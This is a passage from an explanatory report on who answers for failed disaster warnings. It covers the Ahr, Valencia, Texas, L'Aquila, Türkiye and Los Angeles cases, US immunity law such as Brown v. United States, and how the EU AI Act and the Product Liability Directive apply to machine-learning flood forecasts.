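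The criminal case is almost certainly over. The chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz upheld the closure in October 2025 after a review that produced a final note of about 540 pages. Some relatives wanted independent judges to examine the evidence in public, but Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Koblenz's *Ahrtal FAQ* explains that German law forbids prosecutors to bring charges if they think an acquittal is more likely than a conviction. In June 2026 a higher court rejected a request to force charges from the parents of Johanna Orth, a 22-year-old victim, leaving them only a constitutional complaint (Express' *Eltern von Opfer (22) kämpfen vergeblich* gives the history).

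The state has asked a court in Trier to remove Pföhler's pension altogether because of breaches of duty in the flood. Rhein-Zeitung's *Pension von Ex-Landrat gekürzt* (2026) reports that disciplinary proceedings began in August 2021, paused during the criminal investigation and had already reduced his payments. As of 3 December 2026, the court had not set a hearing date, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Disziplinarklage gegen Pföhler* (2026).

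### Valencia, October 2024

On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in and around Valencia, in eastern Spain. The weather agency had issued a red warning, its highest, before 8 a.m. The University of Valencia had already cancelled the day's classes.

Much of the water came down the Poyo ravine, a usually dry channel that runs through the suburbs south of the city. At 16:13 the river authority emailed the regional emergency centre that the flow there had dropped below 30 cubic metres per second. Its next email about the ravine, at 18:43, gave a flow of 1,686. Officials had been meeting since 17:00 to coordinate the response, but much of their attention was on the Forata dam, which they feared might fail.

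The regional government controlled the phone alert and sent it at 20:11, when water had been in the streets of some towns for more than an hour. The message told people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to go upstairs, and many victims died on ground floors or in garages. It had hardly rained in some of the flooded suburbs, so residents there had little reason to expect a flood.

The regional government blamed the national government's river authority for the two-and-a-half-hour gap between emails. A judge in the nearby town of Catarroja has focused on the regional government. Her two formal suspects are Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister for emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, Pradas's deputy. In an order of October 2026, the judge wrote that deaths in the La Torre district could have been avoided if the two had done their jobs (Barrionuevo, 2026, *La jueza de la DANA señala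 a Pradas y Argüeso*). She thought an alert telling people to move to upper floors could have saved lives.

*La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (Marco, 2026) reports that the judge also criticised the authorities for telling people to stay indoors, which she considers the wrong measure for people on ground floors and in garages. The same alert, sent two hours earlier, would have kept drivers off the roads but might have left some people in the most dangerous part of their building.

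Carlos Mazón, the region's president at the time, did not reach the coordination meeting until after the alert had gone out. He resigned a year later but kept his seat in the regional parliament, so only a higher court can try him. In late October 2026 he was taking part in the case as what *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (Marco, 2026) calls a kind of "potential" suspect. *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida* (Marco, 2026) reports that the judge has declined to open a general investigation of the mayors of the flooded towns because they had no legal duty to protect residents in this emergency. It also reports that she was still collecting evidence in November, including on a failed meeting that the regional government had called about the risk at the Forata dam. In September she had extended the investigation by six months (*La jueza de la DANA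 prorroga seis meses más la instrucción*, El Plural, 2026), so a trial is unlikely before 2027.

The investigating judge's statements that deaths were avoidable are preliminary, and the defence has not yet answered them at trial. She also applied a lower standard than the near certainty that the German prosecutors needed.

### Texas Hill Country, July 2025

The flood on the Guadalupe River in the early hours of 4 July 2025 gave people much less time. The US National Weather Service issued a flood watch, a notice that flooding is possible, on the afternoon of 3 July. It forecast one to three inches of rain, with five to seven in a few places, but some places got more than ten. At 1:14 a.m. the service issued a flash flood warning for Kerr County that also went to mobile phones, and at 4:03 a.m. it declared a flash flood emergency, its most urgent message. Upstream, the river rose more than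 20 feet in about an hour and a half.

The county could send its own alerts but was slow to do so. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked the dispatcher to use CodeRED, a commercial service that sends messages to residents who have signed up. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it. Some residents got a message about an hour later, and others did not get one until after 10 a.m. At a hearing that summer, the county's emergency coordinator told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep.

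More than 130 people died across central Texas, including 27 girls and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a summer camp beside the river. At Mo-Ranch, another riverside camp, a staff member saw the water rising at about 1 a.m. The camp moved about 70 people to higher ground, and everyone at the camp survived.

The bereaved families' lawsuits have mainly targeted Camp Mystic. In June 2026 the camp faced five wrongful-death suits and wanted to settle them in private arbitration (Hunt, 2026, *Parents of girls who died at Camp Mystic*). The next month it moved one suit to federal court, citing bankruptcy. *Camp Mystic moves flood lawsuit to federal court, citing bankruptcy* (Vasquez, 2026) describes the move as adding to the uncertainty over all five. In November the parents of eight-year-old Mary Grace Baker filed another suit, alleging gross negligence by the camp's operators (Kite, 2026, *Parents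 of 8-year-old girl killed in Camp Mystic flood*).

These lawsuits may establish what the camp's staff knew and when they should have moved the children. They are much less likely to explain why the rain forecast was too low or why the county took so long to send a message. They focus on those the families can sue, who may not include the person whose decision mattered most.

### L'Aquila: convicted for reassurance

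The best-known prosecution over a hazard warning concerned the lack of one in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. Small earthquakes had shaken the city for months when members of the national commission on major risks met there on 31 March to assess the danger. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, wrongly told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, a strong earthquake killed 309 people.

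Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter and causing injury through negligence. They accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. Many headlines wrongly reported that the charge was failing to predict the earthquake. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a tremor. Relatives testified that some victims had stayed in bed that night because of the reassurance.

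In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge accepted that the reassurance had led to 29 of the deaths. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts but upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, the official who had spoken to the public, and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed the ruling a year later.

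The relatives' evidence helps to explain why Italian judges convicted someone when German prosecutors could not bring charges. A daughter can describe how her father changed his plans after hearing a statement, but nobody can say how a victim on the Ahr would have responded to a message that never came. Officials may therefore run a greater legal risk by giving false reassurance than by saying nothing, although failing to warn people can lead to just as many deaths.

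The commission could have informed people better by giving them a rough probability of a large earthquake and advice on which buildings were unsafe. Seismologists cannot predict earthquakes, but they knew that a swarm of tremors makes a large one more likely. The chance on any given day usually stays below 1%, which is too low to justify evacuating a city for weeks but may be high enough for a family in an old stone house to sleep elsewhere.

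The verdict may also have made officials more cautious. In January 2013, three months after the convictions, thousands of people in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany spent a night outside their homes because the authorities had passed on a message about a possible further tremor. No damaging earthquake came that night. One episode is not enough to establish that fear of prosecution caused the alarm, but officials who had just seen colleagues convicted of reassuring people could be expected to respond this way.

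### Alerts that software got wrong

In all these cases, a person had to decide whether to send the message, but Google's system sends earthquake alerts automatically. Android phones detect shaking with their motion sensors, and Google's servers combine the signals, estimate the earthquake's size and alert phones further away before the strongest waves arrive. A "Be Aware" alert is an ordinary notification for light shaking, while a "Take Action" alert takes over the screen and sounds even if the phone is on silent.

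On 6 February 2023, an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck southern Türkiye at 4:17 a.m. Google's earthquake warning system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. Google told the BBC in July 2025 that about 10 million people could have received a "Take Action" alert, with up to 35 seconds' notice, but the system sent only 469. Another half a million people got a quieter alert, which would have woken very few of them.

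An increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so even the higher estimate understated the earthquake's energy by a factor of more than 20,000. Some of the error is unavoidable, because a large earthquake takes a minute or more to unfold and the system has to estimate its magnitude within seconds. But Google's researchers later revised the method and reran it on the recorded data, and the new version would have sent about 10 million "Take Action" alerts. The system had detected the earthquake but underestimated an extreme event, much as the single-forecast weather models underestimated record heat.

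The disclosure came almost two and a half years after the earthquake. Until then, people in Türkiye and other countries could not know how badly the service had performed during it. Google describes its alerts as a supplement to national warning systems, but Türkiye had no national service that sent earthquake warnings to the public's phones.

Los Angeles County had the opposite problem on 9 January 2025. With several large fires burning, staff prepared an evacuation warning for a small area near the new Kenneth fire, but at about 4 p.m. it went to phones across the county, which has about 10 million residents. The message referred only to "your area", so other residents could not tell that it wasn't meant for them. A correction followed about 20 minutes later, but some phones kept receiving stray alerts into the next day.

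A May 2025 report by Congressman Robert Garcia found that staff had drawn the right area and saved it in software from Genasys, a private company. The outline then failed to reach the national alert gateway, possibly because of a network fault, and the software did not warn the operator that it was missing. Without an outline, the alert went to the whole county. Genasys has since added safeguards. The case shows that having a person approve each message may not catch every mistake, because the operator approved a correct alert and the public received a different one.

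Two nights earlier, the same county had been far too slow to order an evacuation. The Eaton fire began soon after 6 p.m. on 7 January, but western Altadena did not receive an evacuation order until about 3:25 a.m. Nearly everyone the fire killed was in that part of town. The late order was a much more serious failure than the false alert, although the false alert reached far more people.

### Errors made with AI

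None of these investigations blamed a machine learning forecast, but that is weak evidence that such forecasts are safe. The floods in the Ahr valley and Valencia happened before the US hurricane center and the European weather centre put machine learning models into regular service, and the Texas lawsuits are about a camp. The German case took almost five years to reach its last ordinary court, so a badly wrong forecast in 2026 might not appear in a court's findings until the 2030s.

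The documented errors are smaller and come from generative AI, which produces text and pictures, rather than from forecasting models. In January 2026 The Washington Post reported that a US National Weather Service office had published an AI-generated map of a wind forecast for Idaho with nonexistent towns, including one called "Whata Bod". The office took the map down. The incorrect chatbot-made graphic of Hurricane Isaias's winds, described earlier, was more serious because it concerned a live storm.

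Local people can easily spot an invented town, and the error probably harmed nobody, but a map that put real towns on the wrong side of a warning boundary would look normal. Agencies that use these tools therefore need to check the place names and boundaries in every graphic against the original forecast.

### Forecast or action?

The table separates the estimate of the danger from what people and software did with it.

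| | Estimate of the danger | Step from estimate to action |
|---|---|---|
| **Ahr valley** | Far too low in the morning, much better by evening | Weak command, late and unclear advice |
| **Valencia** | Good for rain, with a long gap in river data | Late alert that left out the safest action |
| **Texas** | Rain too low, but a warning about three hours before the worst flooding | Slow county alerts, sleeping residents and officials |
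| **L'Aquila** | Higher risk known, but no prediction possible | False reassurance |
| **Türkiye alerts** | Far too low | Automatic, and followed the wrong estimate |
| **Los Angeles alert** | Correct | Software lost the target area |

The estimate was clearly the main failure only in Türkiye. Before most of the victims of the three floods died, officials had information that justified stronger action, though on the Ahr they had it only in the evening. A more accurate model would not have prevented the failures in Kerr County, where the coordinator was asleep, or in Valencia, where officials did not tell people to go upstairs.

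Forecasts still matter. The best chance to save people on the Ahr was a daytime evacuation, and the prosecutors found that the morning's forecasts did not require one. A better forecast that morning might have helped more than a better command team in the evening.

Investigations that look for someone to blame also tend to give forecast errors too little weight. If the forecast is too low, everyone who followed it acted reasonably, and prosecutors have nobody to charge. When a machine learning model that underestimates extremes is used before a disaster, an inquiry might find that the forecaster, the agency and the mayor had all done their jobs, even though the model's error was the most important fact in the case. Investigators would need to ask separately whether the agency had good reason to rely on that model for that kind of event.

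### The nights nobody investigates

Governments usually order an inquiry only after a disaster, or after a false alarm as large as the one in Los Angeles. Inquiries therefore face the forecaster's dilemma described earlier, and can mistake a good decision with a bad outcome for a bad decision.

An inquiry that examines only missed floods cannot tell whether the duty officer was right not to warn. Suppose the forecast gave a 3% chance before each of the three floods that the agency in the earlier example missed with its 5% warning threshold. Those three days alone could make the officer look negligent. Suppose also that the officer saw the same 3% forecast on 97 other days, when the river stayed in its banks. The forecasts were then calibrated, and the officer was right not to warn, because warning on all 100 days would have cost $100 million and prevented only $60 million in losses.

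The same bias affects the search for causes. In both the Ahr valley and Kerr County, a senior official was absent during the critical hours. If officials are absent just as often on nights when warnings go well, their absence may explain little. German prosecutors concluded that Pföhler's presence would probably have changed nothing, because he would have followed the operations team's advice.

Comparing places that faced the same danger helps a little. Mo-Ranch moved its guests on the night when Camp Mystic lost 27 people, and the University of Valencia closed on a day when many employers stayed open. These cases show that some people could and did act on the available information. But they too are cited only because the floods came. If the university had also closed before several storms that did no damage, people might remember it as overcautious.

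To correct the bias, an inquiry would need records from ordinary nights, including the forecasts, who was on duty, how long each decision took and what happened next. Many agencies already store their forecasts and warnings, but decisions not to warn usually leave no record, and an inquiry into a missed warning most needs those decisions for comparison.

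## Laws, rulings and official rules: who answers

Courts and regulators have powers that most inquiries lack, such as ordering someone to pay compensation or to stop using a model. They have rarely had to consider machine learning forecasts, so an invented case is the easiest way to show how their rules would apply. Suppose a river floods an American town at 1 a.m. and six people die. Four parties had a part in the warning.

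| Party | What it did | What it would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| **Model maker** (a company) | Supplied a machine learning river model, which gave a 2% chance of flooding at 6 p.m. | Whether it knew that the model underestimated such floods |
| **Weather service** | Has a 5% warning threshold. Its forecaster followed the model, though a physics-based one gave 9%, and warned only at 11 p.m., when gauges upstream rose | Why it adopted the model, and why the forecaster preferred it |
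| **Emergency manager** (county) | Ordered an evacuation 50 minutes after the warning | The delay |
| **Alert operator** (a contractor) | Sent the order to phones on the wrong side of the river | The error, and why nobody caught it |

Legislators, reporters and voters can demand explanations from all four, and can end an official's career. Courts are more selective, and the victims' families would find it very hard to sue the weather service, even though it made the most important decision that evening.

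### The fishermen's suit

People can sue the US government only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many suits over negligence by federal employees. The most important exception for disaster warnings covers any "discretionary function or duty", meaning decisions that Congress left to officials' judgement. It applies even if an official abused that discretion.

The leading case on forecasts concerns two lobster boats, the Fairwind and the Sea Fever, which left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank on 21 November 1980. The National Weather Service had forecast good weather. By the time it issued a gale warning at 5 a.m. the next day, the boats were already in the gale and could not turn back. Winds later passed 70 knots. The Fairwind sank, killing three of its four crew, and the sea swept a man off the Sea Fever.

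A weather buoy on Georges Bank had been sending erratic wind readings since September, and the national centre had stopped passing them to forecasters. A replacement buoy had gone adrift, and so had the one meant to fill in for it. The families argued that a working buoy would have revealed the storm in time. The trial judge agreed and awarded them $1.25 million, according to the journalist Kohn.

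An appeals court overturned the award. Writing for the court in *Brown v. United States of America*, Aldrich (1986) assumed that leaving the buoy unrepaired had been unreasonable, but still held that the government was not liable. Aldrich contrasted the case with an earlier one in which the coast guard had let a lighthouse go dark. The government was liable there because it had told sailors, in an official list, that the light was working. In Brown, the government had never told the fishermen that the buoy was working, but had given them a prediction, which they could expect to be wrong often.

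Aldrich also argued that the families' reasoning would apply to every public service, because every service has users who rely on it. If reliance created a duty, the exception would protect the government only against people who did not use the service. An expert could always testify that a proper forecast needed more buoys, more staff or "more advanced computers".

This argument is persuasive about budgets, since a judge is badly placed to decide how many buoys the country should buy, but less so about maintenance. The families' lawyer, Michael Latti, saw the question as whether the government had encouraged fishermen to rely on a buoy-based forecast and then failed to fix a key buoy. Judge Pettine, who agreed with the result, partly accepted this principle. He thought that the government must maintain a particular component once it offers it for people to rely on, but that the fishermen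 had relied on the forecast as a whole.

A second exception bars claims arising from misrepresentation, including careless misstatements. In *National Manufacturing Co. v. United States* (1954), another appeals court applied both exceptions, along with a 1928 flood-control law, to claims over misleading information about a flood on the Kansas River. Courts have mostly confined the misrepresentation exception to financial losses. A family suing over a death would therefore have a better chance of overcoming it than a shop suing over ruined stock, but would still face the discretionary-function exception.

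### Would discretion cover a machine learning model?

Courts apply the discretionary-function exception in two steps. They first ask whether the decision involved judgement or choice, or whether a statute, regulation or policy prescribed what to do. If it involved judgement, they then ask whether it was the kind of judgement that involves social, economic or political policy. In *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States*, Kagan, West and colleagues (2009) argued for the government that forecasting meets both conditions.

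Courts have applied the second condition to forecasts, reasoning that the weather service has to weigh its budget and the danger of warning too often. One ruling cited the service's policy of seeking the highest detection rate with the fewest possible false alarms. Legally, choosing a warning threshold is therefore a policy decision as well as a calculation.

Choosing a machine learning model, or refusing to adopt a better one, would almost certainly count as protected discretion, because both are decisions about computers, money and acceptable error. The forecaster's decision to believe 2% instead of 9% is also a judgement. The families in the hypothetical flood would probably lose a lawsuit against the weather service, however poor the model's record, though no court appears to have ruled on such a case.

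The protection is weaker where a rule leaves no room for judgment. Kagan and colleagues' case concerned a 2003 plane crash that the plane's owner and insurer blamed on severe turbulence. The weather service's instructions stated that an advisory to pilots "will be issued" when such turbulence occurs or is expected. The courts accepted that this made an advisory mandatory, but only after a forecaster had decided that the turbulence was happening or likely, which no forecaster had done.

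Suppose the service replaced that decision with a rule to issue a warning whenever the model's forecast probability is 5% or more. If the forecast was 7% and staff failed to send the warning, the families could argue that there was no discretion left to protect. If it was 2%, as in the invented flood, the rule would not require a warning, and the decision to adopt the rule was itself discretionary. Automation could therefore expose an agency to lawsuits for failing to act on a model's forecast, but not for choosing a bad model.

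Skipping a required test might also remove the protection. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the source of the two-step test, the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because they alleged that officials had licensed it without safety data that the rules required. Families could make the same argument if a weather service started using a model without a test that a federal rule specifically required.

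A false statement of fact is also different from a bad prediction. If a public flood map displayed "updated one hour ago" but had not been updated since noon, the case would be closer to the dark lighthouse case than to the buoy case. But Aldrich held that the government had no duty to tell mariners it had stopped using the buoy's wind data. By the same reasoning, an agency could replace or retrain its model without telling anyone.

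### The county, the contractor and the company

State law, not the federal act, governs suits against the county and its emergency manager. Many states protect officials who manage emergencies unless they acted wilfully or with gross negligence, and a 50-minute delay on a confused night might not count as either. The manager's greater risk is political, because a legislative committee can ask about the delay without having to prove that an earlier order would have saved anyone.

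The alert operator is a private contractor and does not automatically share the county's immunity. Its contract may limit what it owes the county, but the families did not sign it. Sending an order to the wrong side of the river is also a clear mistake, and easier to prove than a bad forecast. The phone companies that carried the alert are better protected, because federal law shields carriers in the national system from liability for failing to transmit an alert.

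The families could also sue the model maker, but it would be difficult. US courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product whose maker is liable without proof of carelessness. The company would argue that a trained forecaster had seen a conflicting forecast and made her own choice. One flood after a 2% forecast does not prove that the model was bad, so the families would need the record of its past forecasts, which the company may hold.

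Sometimes the weather service is also partly the maker of the model. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* describes how NOAA built its models by further training Google DeepMind's GraphCast on the agency's own data. If one of those models missed a storm, Google could blame NOAA's retraining, and NOAA's decision to retrain the model would be hard to challenge in court.

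### Europe's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, such as testing, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. A stand-alone system is high-risk only if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive. The list covers eight areas, and the uses in it include neither weather forecasting nor public warning.

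The closest entry in the AI Act's list of high-risk systems concerns emergency calls. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* quotes it as covering systems that classify such calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters and other first responders. Software that decided which flooded households to rescue first would therefore be high-risk, but the forecast that determined whether those households got a warning would not.

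A flood forecast might still qualify as high-risk under another entry, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as roads and the supply of water or electricity. The European Commission's draft examples of safety components include a system that links live water levels to the operation of locks and one that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. In the same draft, the Commission does not treat a system that warns electricity grid operators of a coming outage as high-risk, because the warning is one of several precautions and the operators decide what to do.

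A public flood forecast is more like the grid example, since it informs people who then act. But the examples are hard to reconcile, because the grid example depends partly on a human operator, and under the same guidelines human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The sewage system also only makes a prediction.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component partly by whether it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A flood model meets that part of the definition, but to be high-risk it must also be part of listed infrastructure. A river forecast could therefore be high-risk if it automatically closed a road, but not if it was only sent to residents. A developer could not avoid the high-risk classification by selling the forecast and the road-closing software separately, because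 under the guidelines, linked systems are assessed as a whole.

None of these duties applies yet. The amendments postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems on the list, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The Commission consulted on a draft of the guidelines until 23 July 2026, and even the final version will not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

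According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act applies to companies outside the EU that place AI systems on the EU market. If an agency turns such a company's general forecasting model into a high-risk system, the agency takes over the company's duties as maker. The company must normally still supply documentation and explain known ways the model fails, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A licence term to that effect could therefore leave an agency without the information it most needs about extremes.

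### Software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could help victims more directly. It lets people claim compensation for death, injury or property damage from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether installed or used over the internet. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will cover products placed on the market after that date.

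Two limits of the EU's current product liability directive matter for forecasts. It exempts free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity, and it does not count information as a product. The Court of Justice also excluded information under the previous directive, in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader had a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

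A river model that a company sells to a flood agency is software, so the directive should cover it. A web page that gives a 2% chance of flooding looks more like the horseradish column. A paid service that sends forecasts straight into an agency's warning software falls between the two, and courts will have to decide which it resembles more.

Victims would also have to show a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The natural test for a forecasting model is its record. If floods follow 6% of the forecasts that put the chance of flooding at 2%, its forecasts are misleading. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would ease the problem of proof that ended the German criminal case over the Ahr flood, but only in claims against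 a maker. Claims against the authorities depend on each country's own law.

### American rules for government AI

The United States has rules for federal agencies but no equivalent list for private companies. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as health and public safety. It lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including the safety-critical functions of emergency services.

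An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but their chief AI officers can waive requirements if they explain why in writing.

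The phrase "a principal basis" is difficult to apply. OMB notes that AI can be part of a high-impact decision without being a principal basis for it. A weather service spokesperson, quoted by TechSpot, described NOAA's machine learning models as a supplement to physics-based ones, not a replacement. On that description, the rules might not cover them. But in the invented flood, the forecaster had two conflicting forecasts and followed the machine learning one. Its output was the main reason for the decision not to warn, even though it was one of several sources on her screen.

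An agency could decide whether a model is a principal basis for warnings by checking how often forecasters side with it in disagreements near the warning threshold. If they do so in most cases, the model is a principal basis, even if the agency's manual describes it differently. As under the EU guidelines, a person's approval does not by itself exempt a system from this classification.

NOAA does not appear to have published a decision on whether its forecasting models are high-impact. *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Epley, 2025) reports that NOAA's parent, the Department of Commerce, had not yet issued its own definition of the term. The department keeps a central inventory of AI uses, and its chief information officer must approve each one and can have noncompliant systems shut down. The plan does not discuss forecasts. A shutdown during hurricane season could be dangerous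 if forecasters had come to depend on the model, so they would need a tested alternative.

NOAA's other documents are more about building AI than about who is accountable for it. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI/ML) Strategy (2026-2031)*, from the modelling office, lists calibration and verification among its objectives, which is encouraging, but neither objective identifies the person who accepts the risk.

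### One official voice

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and water, holds that official warnings should come from national services. If several bodies issue conflicting warnings, people may follow the wrong one or wait to see who is right. In June 2025 WMO's executive council agreed an action plan on AI that upholds national services as the "single authoritative voice" (WMO, 2025). The council also set up an advisory group on AI to provide oversight and guidance. WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* reports that the full membership then approved technical regulations meant to get this role written into national law.

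The principle makes it clear who should answer for a warning, but it works only if the national service can do the job. Meteorological Technology International reported that half of the first 30 countries chosen for help under the UN's early warning programme had services with only basic forecasting and monitoring capacity, and almost a quarter had less than that. The WMO's own ability to help is shrinking. WMO (2026) reported that members owed 77.8 million Swiss francs to its regular budget at the end of May 2026, and that its head, Celeste Saulo, warned that putting off AI training would open gaps "that take a decade to close".

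Makers of forecasting models, such as Google DeepMind, rely on the same principle in notices that direct users to official warnings. This is good advice, and it also makes the agency responsible for the warning. But a company that takes credit for a successful warning, as Google DeepMind did over Hurricane Melissa, can reasonably expect questions when a warning fails.

The notice may also refer people back to the same forecast if the national service bases its own on the company's model. Where the national service issues no flash flood warnings, the notice refers people to a warning that does not exist. Google's help page for its urban flash flood model describes the output as "early warnings" for individuals and authorities and does not refer readers to an official service.

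Such notices have limited legal force. A company cannot use one to escape the European product directive, although a clear notice may affect how much safety people were entitled to expect. Small print should count for less when a phone alert looks more alarming and specific, because people woken by a full-screen flood alert will not treat it as a research product.

### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

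In a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn make it hard to assign blame fairly. We normally hold people responsible for what they can control and foresee. If a machine's behaviour comes from its training instead of its maker's instructions, the maker may be unable to foresee it and the user unable to control it, so blaming either may be unfair. The invented flood fits this description because nobody wrote the rule that produced the 2%, and the forecaster could not see why the model had given it.

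In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an accident with an automated system tends to fall instead on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers. The forecaster in the invented flood is in this position. She did not choose the model or set the threshold, and may never have seen the model's record on large floods, but she had 9% on her screen and did not act on it.

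A common reply is that official warnings leave no gap in responsibility, because a named weather service chose the model and issued the warning. It is responsible for both, as it would be for a faulty radar. This is a good answer to Matthias, because even if the service may not foresee a particular error, it can foresee that a model trained on a few decades of weather will sometimes miss extremes, and can decide whether to accept that risk.

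The reply is less convincing about what happens afterwards. The US weather service can be responsible in principle and still owe the families nothing. That has little to do with machine learning, since the fishermen's families also got nothing, and their case involved a conventional forecast from 1980. Naming an issuer also doesn't protect the person on duty. The hurricane center's forecast discussions name the forecaster who wrote them but not the people who approved the models. OMB's requirement for a signed acceptance of risk would help, because it would identify an official who accepted the model's known weaknesses before the flood.

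### Records that outsiders can check

If courts seldom examine forecasts, the public depends more on records. An archive of forecasts would show that the river model gave 2% and the physics-based model 9%, and when the forecaster could have seen each figure. The archive also has to record the model's version, because the maker may have replaced it by the time anyone asks. Google DeepMind has released the code and trained weights of its cyclone models, so outsiders can make a stronger check by rerunning an old forecast, if somebody has kept the starting data.

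Published verification, like the hurricane center's annual review, lets people judge a single failure against a longer record. Suppose that on 200 past evenings the river model put the chance of a flood at about 2% while the physics-based model put it at 5% or more. If floods followed four times, the forecaster was right to trust the river model, even though people died on the night in question. If floods followed 14 times, the true risk was about 7%, the service should have been warning people all along, and the failure was the service's rather than the forecaster's. At 20 such evenings a year, though, this evidence would take ten years to collect, and the service would probably replace the model before then.

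A log of overrides records when forecasters depart from a model, and can show whether their changes improve forecasts. For the invented flood, the log would be empty because the forecaster followed the model. A useful log must also record when forecasters accept the model's output and what other guidance differed from it. The testbed trials showed that the logging software needs checking too.

Logs can also encourage the overtrust they are meant to detect, because a forecaster who knows that lawyers or legislators may read every override might decide that following the model is safer for her. An agency could reduce this risk by reviewing a whole season's overrides, including the ones that turned out well, and by treating unquestioned acceptance of the model's forecast as seriously as a mistaken override.

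American law puts little pressure on agencies to publish any of this. Aldrich called it "highly reasonable" for the government not to disclose how its forecasting system works, partly because disclosure would invite more lawsuits. Yet an agency that is largely immune from suits over its forecasts risks little by being open about them. A contractor or model maker without that immunity has more reason to keep its records private, so an agency would need to write access to them into the contract before a flood.

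Government auditors can also examine AI used in warnings without waiting for a disaster. Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that auditors reviewed the service's use of AI to translate its forecasts and warnings and found no long-term plan for the project. Auditors could also ask whether the service has a long-term plan for its forecasting models, who accepted the risk of using them, and on what evidence.
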